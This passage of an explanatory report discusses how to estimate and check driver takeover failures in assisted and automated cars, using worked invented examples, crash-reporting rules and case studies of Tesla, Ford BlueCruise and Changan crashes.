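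Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.1% of stops cause harm on a clear day, when the car usually reaches the hard shoulder, and 1% cause harm at night in rain. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each use the system for an hour a day, about 360 takeovers fail daily. The resulting stops cause harm 3.3 times a day, and 99% of that harm happens at night in rain.

The monitoring system detects most unavailable drivers, and the first formula counts each detection as a success. But if a detected driver doesn't wake up, the car still comes to a stop. If none of the detected drivers woke up, these stops would cause harm another 1.4 times a day, bringing the total to 4.7.

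### Which change helps most

The sum shows where an improvement pays off. Each row changes only one thing in the invented example:

| Change | Failures per 1,000 hours of the original driving |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Miss rates halved | 3.3 |
| No unavailable driver ever missed | 3.0 |
| Lead time of 12 s instead of 10 s | 1.9 |
| System never used at night in rain | 0.4 |
| System hands over whenever night rain begins | 6.9 |

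In this example, two more seconds of lead time help far more than a perfect monitor, because most failures are late takeovers by available drivers. The true gain from the extra time would be slightly smaller, since drivers take over a little more slowly when they have more time. The ranking depends on the inputs. If 15% of drivers at night in rain were unavailable instead of 4%, unavailable drivers missed by the monitor would cause about half the failures in that class.

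A better monitor may reduce harm even less than it reduces failures. When the camera detects a sleeping driver it would previously have missed, the car still has to stop unless the warning wakes the driver. Earlier detection helps mainly if the car uses the extra time to reach a safer place.

Narrowing the operational design domain has the largest effect, but the last two rows show that it can either reduce or increase failures. If the automation checks the forecast and refuses to start, the night-rain failures disappear from the sum, although the driver then has to drive through the rain manually. If it starts anyway and hands over when the rain arrives, each spell of rain adds a takeover request. The last row assumes that spells of night rain last an hour on average, which gives one request per hour of rain instead of 0.5, and that drivers fail as often per request as before. Under these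 assumptions, failures almost double. A system with a narrower domain therefore needs to warn the driver long before it reaches the boundary.

### Where the sum breaks

The formula multiplies separate measurements, which is safe only if the failures don't share a cause. Suppose a takeover fails in 6.5% of requests at night in rain, and the automatic stop fails 1% of the time. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.065% of requests. But the spray that led to the request may also hide the lane markings the car needs to stop in its lane. If the stop fails in 20% of the cases where the takeover failed, both fail in 1.3% of requests, which is 20 times as often.

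Dividing the domain into classes removes some of this dependence, provided that the tester measures takeovers and stops in the same conditions, such as rain. Dependence within a class remains, for example when the camera rates a driver as available who is drowsy and slow to respond.

Adding identical backup parts doesn't solve the problem either. If each of two cameras fails once in 1,000 trips and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same trip once in a million. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as dirt on the windscreen, both will fail about once in 20,000 trips. Kröger and Brettin point to the nuclear industry, which learned that adding components can't achieve extremely low failure rates unless the components also differ in design.

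Drivers may also change their behaviour because of the safety layers. Karakaya describes an experiment by Ichinose and colleagues in which all 28 drivers took over within 10 seconds. Three of the 14 who had been told that the car could stop by itself then crashed, compared with one of the 14 who hadn't. The difference could easily be chance, but if the effect is real, the sum has no term for it. Suppose a new camera halves the miss rate at night in rain, but drivers who trust it fall asleep twice as often. The share of failed requests in that class would fall from 6.5% to 6.3%, instead of to the 5.9% expected if drivers behaved as before.

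Finally, the total can look more precise than its inputs. If the 5.5% in the example came from three late drivers out of 55, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The total would then lie between 1.5 and 8.2 failures per 1,000 hours, even if every other input were exact. Estimating the share to within about two percentage points would take roughly 500 drivers. The tester should vary each input across its plausible range, see which one changes the total most, and use the next trials to measure that input better. In this example, that means testing more drivers at night in rain and getting a better count of how often the car asks them to take over.

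## Checking the measures against real driving

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each issue one takeover request a day produces about 4,200 takeovers an hour, six times the total analysed in the 2025 UK trial. The drivers are ordinary owners who don't know they are being tested. Researchers can therefore use field data to check trial estimates, but only if somebody collects the records and knows how many hours the cars drove.

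### What to count

| Count | What it checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover requests per hour, by scenario class | How often drivers have to take over | It falls if owners stop using the system in rain |
| Requests that nobody answers in time | The share of drivers who are late or unavailable | It leaves out drivers who respond in time but badly |
| Minimum risk manoeuvres | How often the car has to stop by itself | It doesn't show what happened after the stop |
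| Attention reminders and lockouts at Level 2 | How well drivers supervise | It falls when drivers learn to satisfy the sensor |
| Crashes in the seconds after a handover | Takeover quality | It leaves out near misses |

A count of automatic stops needs a note of what followed each one, because two incidents in China would both count as successes if a log recorded only "stop completed". On 1 February 2026, a newly qualified driver in Jiangxi took both hands off the wheel of a borrowed car to try its assisted driving. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the system detected no hands on the wheel and stopped the car, and a lorry then ran into the back of it, injuring nobody. A second report from Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a car that stopped in the third lane of an expressway on 28 February with its hazard lights on, forcing the traffic behind to swerve round it. Police found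 the driver asleep after a night shift.

Crash statistics need a time window to capture crashes that happen soon after a handover. In the United States, a Level 2 system counts as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without such a window, the figures would leave out a system that switched itself off a second before impact. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) describes a crash that happened seconds after the driver took control from the assistance system.

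The window also allows a fair comparison with manual driving. If a fleet makes 100,000 takeovers, the 30-second windows after them add up to 833 hours. The manufacturer can compare crashes in those hours with crashes in 833 hours of manual driving on the same roads.

Near crashes are more common than crashes, so they give an earlier signal. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two such signals to the UN group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The tests used US recordings of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer would still have to show that these signals work as well just after a takeover.

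### Which records exist, and who sees them

UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which the United Nations says is for determining the interactions between the driving system and the driver. It logs each time the driving system switches on or off, each takeover request and its cause, each minimum risk manoeuvre and each detected collision. These entries can be used to count requests, unanswered requests and stops, but not to measure takeover quality, because they don't include lane position or mirror checks. The log also stays in the car, so the manufacturer has to collect the entries before anyone can count unanswered requests across a whole fleet.

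Regulation 185 adds a duty to monitor systems in service and report to the authorities, but the details are unsettled. In September 2026 Britain listed open questions about what a car must record and the manufacturer must report after the car stops itself because the fallback user failed to take over. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the reporting rules for the next phase of the work.

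In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required crash reports since July 2021. A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, a vehicle was towed, or the crash involved a road user such as a pedestrian. A separate part of the order covers Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA publishes most of the reports, with gaps. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but withheld the details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) make the same complaint about three more deaths. The public can learn little from such reports about why the driver did not prevent the crash.

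The US federal rule for crash recorders covers basics such as speed and braking but not automation, even after a 2024 amendment that lengthened the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. Manufacturers may record more, and a study for NHTSA found that they store between 9 and 405 extra items, but no comparable extra item was common to more than 9 of the 15 manufacturers. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems before a crash, which the NTSB expects to capture Level 2 use as well.

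### Why a crash count needs driving time

Suppose one manufacturer's system crashes 40 times in 100 million miles and another's crashes 10 times in 5 million miles. The first has four times as many crashes as the second but only a fifth of its crash rate.

The American Level 2 reports list crashes without the miles driven, and manufacturers differ in how many of their crashes they know about. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and only two other manufacturers had reported more than 31. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the mobile network, which was the source of 83% of its reports. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them.

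Manufacturers can be late to learn of crashes. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Its data programmes don't transmit whether an airbag has fired. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some Level 2 crashes, and asked NHTSA to require cars to notify their manufacturer of crashes automatically.

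Crash reports also need sorting. NHTSA's investigators excluded 377 of the 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use because another driver was at fault, the system was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear.

### How manufacturers calculate their safety claims

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles per crash in which an airbag or a similar explosive device fired. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies two problems with such data. First, Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, because a damaged antenna or a lack of mobile signal can prevent the car from reporting it. Second, airbags fire in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, so a rate based on airbags can't be compared with one based on police reports.

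The second problem can create most of an apparent advantage. If a manufacturer reports one airbag crash per 5 million miles, while the national figure is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, the system looks ten times safer. But if airbags fire in 18% of its crashes too, it has one crash of any kind per 900,000 miles, which is 1.8 times better than the national figure. The remaining difference could arise because drivers use Level 2 mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

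A fairer comparison uses similar cars on similar roads. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlights and visibility, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but their manufacturers would have to show this with the same kind of comparison.

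### Comparing the prediction with the count

Before launch, the manufacturer predicts how many takeover requests will go unanswered in a given number of hours and sets the range within which the count should fall. The invented example in the previous section gave 0.38 failed takeovers on clear days and 3.24 at night in rain per 1,000 hours of all driving, or about 36 in total over 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the total will fall between 25 and 48 about 95% of the time.

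The count has to match the prediction's definition. That prediction leaves out sleeping drivers whom the camera detected, so the manufacturer must also leave out requests that the car issued because it had judged the driver unavailable. The recorder makes this possible because it stores the cause of each request. Here are imaginary results:

| Class | Predicted | 95% range | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
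| Clear day | 3.8 | 1 to 8 | 14 |
| Night rain | 32.4 | 22 to 44 | 20 |
| Total | 36.2 | 25 to 48 | 34 |

Drivers fail on clear days almost four times as often as predicted, even though the total looks reassuring. If the prediction were right, 14 or more clear-day failures would occur in about one in 20,000 such comparisons.

The night-rain count is below its predicted range. Drivers may have done better than predicted, some failures may be missing from the records, or owners may have avoided using the system in the rain. If they used it for 500 hours in night rain instead of the expected 1,000, the prediction drops to about 16 failures, and the observed 20 would not be unusual.

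The manufacturer then has to find out which estimate was wrong. It expected about 450 requests in 9,000 clear-day hours. If the cars logged 460, about 3% of drivers failed instead of the predicted 0.84%, so the trials overestimated how well the drivers or the monitoring system perform. If the cars logged 1,700, drivers responded as predicted, but the cars issued requests more often than expected. Either way, the manufacturer should reopen the safety case for that class, tell the authority, and restrict the system or lengthen the warning until new tests explain the difference.

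A manufacturer that checks every month against a 95% range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should fix the schedule in advance and use a wider range for frequent checks. With only 55 drivers tested at night in rain, the predicted range in the same example was 15 to 82 failures in 10,000 hours. Hardly any count would fall outside that range, so a manufacturer that tests few drivers before launch also learns little from the comparison afterwards.

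### Tesla Autopilot: drivers who satisfied the monitor

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autopilot's steering on. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. Where the records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Many of these drivers had enough time to respond but didn't. The drivers had nevertheless met Autopilot's criteria for engagement, so they would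 not have triggered its warnings.

The intervention rate in an unannounced test would probably have revealed this weakness. The crash records can't supply that rate, because they leave out the drivers who braked in time.

In a further 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the steering assistance without realising it, by moving the wheel too firmly, while the cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 that investigators analysed in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override. A useful test would therefore measure how many drivers notice that the steering assistance has stopped.

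On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened the checks just after Autopilot starts and near junctions off the motorway, and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. It added an option to have cruise control switch off too after an accidental override.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, spread over the same three types. NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The new override option was off by default in existing cars, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University,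 told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

Twenty crashes after the update don't prove that it failed. Suppose the fleet had 100 such crashes per billion Autopilot miles before the update and then drove 250 million miles with it. If the update made no difference, we would expect about 25 crashes, and the number would usually fall between 16 and 35. Twenty crashes would therefore be consistent with either no effect or a useful one. To help tell which, NHTSA asked for figures including weekly miles with and without the update, warnings, suspensions, and the crash reduction that Tesla had predicted.

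By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations, and the inquiry into whether the update works appears to still be open.

### Ford BlueCruise: two distracted drivers rated attentive

The two Ford crashes of February and March 2024 left much better records of what the drivers were doing. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the monitor's 5-second timer, so the monitor recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those 5 seconds.

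The system had warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. Euro NCAP currently defines repeated distraction as looking away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, so a test that used glance patterns like his would have exposed the system's weakness. Another warning might still not have been enough, because he had gone back to the screen after the first two.

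In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. A camera image taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded her gaze as on the road for the full 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. Investigators then put one of their own people in an identical car, with a phone in the same position. Whenever that person looked at the phone, the monitor classed the gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column, below the phone, and couldn't detect that the phone blocked the view. Measuring the miss rate for phone use separately for each place where people hold a phone would have revealed this before the car went on sale.

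The records also had gaps. In San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise data saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a loss of power was the reason, but police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on.

In its March 2026 report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to record the system's status and driver alerts, and to have monitors that add up short glances and recognise a phone in the line of sight. The board, which can only make recommendations, had already rated NHTSA's response on recording as unacceptable because NHTSA dropped a planned step towards such a rule in 2025. The board was awaiting a response on monitoring.

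### Tesla Full Self-Driving: warnings that came too late

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the system performs in poor visibility. The number of crashes has since grown to nine, one of them fatal. The system relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and alert the driver. In the nine crashes it failed to detect the problem until too late, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla released an update after the fatal crash, but analysis showed it would have affected only three of the nine.

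Lead time is the weak measure here. A tester would stage glare and increasingly dense fog, record how early the alert comes, and compare that lead time with the time drivers need to take over in the same conditions.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the step that usually precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). Among other things, NHTSA will assess whether the system alerts drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was still gathering evidence on 2 July, when it sent Tesla more questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

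NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It had 62 complaints by December, and many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That addresses who is responsible, but not how many drivers manage to intervene. To measure that, Tesla would need the number of such errors per thousand miles and the share that drivers corrected. Complaints can't provide these figures, since few owners write to a regulator about an error they caught.

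### Changan, October 2025: thirteen seconds without hands

At about 4 a.m. on 2 October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 hit the back of a lorry that had stopped in the fast lane of an unlit expressway in Jiangxi, killing three people. Local officials published their investigation in May 2026. According to Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026), the driver switched on the Level 2 system about 40 seconds before the impact, let go of the wheel about 14 seconds before it, and touched neither pedal in the last 5 seconds.

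News18a reports that the car's recorder registered nobody holding the wheel, and that neither the system nor the driver braked effectively. The reported data don't show where the driver was looking or whether the car gave a warning. Investigators blamed the distracted driver and the illegally stopped lorry. Changan said this version of the system had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and might fail to detect obstacles in poor light.

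Two measures would have exposed the risk. The first is the delay before a hands-off warning. Ford's hands-on mode, for example, waits 15 seconds, so a driver could let go for 13 seconds without hearing a warning, and at 120 km/h the car would travel 433 metres in that time. The second is the intervention rate for a stationary vehicle on an unlit road. A manufacturer that knows its sensors are weak in the dark should test this type of scenario first.

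A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 2 takes effect in January 2027. It requires steering wheels that detect skin contact, combined with cabin monitoring, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. This should stop drivers from using weights on the wheel to imitate their hands, but it will help less with a driver who holds the wheel and expects the car to brake.

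### Why evidence on Level 3 is thin

All four cases concern Level 2. There is no comparable body of evidence for Level 3 cars, largely because few people have driven them and they worked only in narrow conditions. Until recently, the German systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and often switched themselves off, according to S&P Global. Few countries have written the UN's Level 3 rules into national law.

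Like Mercedes-Benz, BMW is withdrawing its Level 3 system in 2026, dropping Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series because demand is too weak to make it profitable. Stellantis shelved its own system in 2025. All three companies had commercial reasons, so the withdrawals are not evidence of whether fallback users took over successfully.

China approved its first two Level 3 car models in December 2025. That month, OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025) collected press reports that the country was delaying mass production of self-driving cars after a fatal accident involving assisted driving. The two approved models will produce data, but at first only from a few roads.

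Small fleets are nearly useless for measuring crash rates. If 1,000 cars each use Level 3 for 50 hours a year at 60 km/h, they cover 3 million km a year. They would need almost four years to drive the 11.6 million collision-free km in the University of York's example, and the system would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Unanswered requests are more informative. At the clear-day rates in the example above, the same 1,000 cars would issue 2,500 requests a year and drivers would leave about 21 unanswered, enough for a rough comparison with the prediction. The comparison would hold only for clear days, since a fleet confined to dry daylight gives no data on night rain. Mercedes-Benz and BMW could still make this comparison, because the cars they have sold under Regulation 157 carry the recorder that logs these events.
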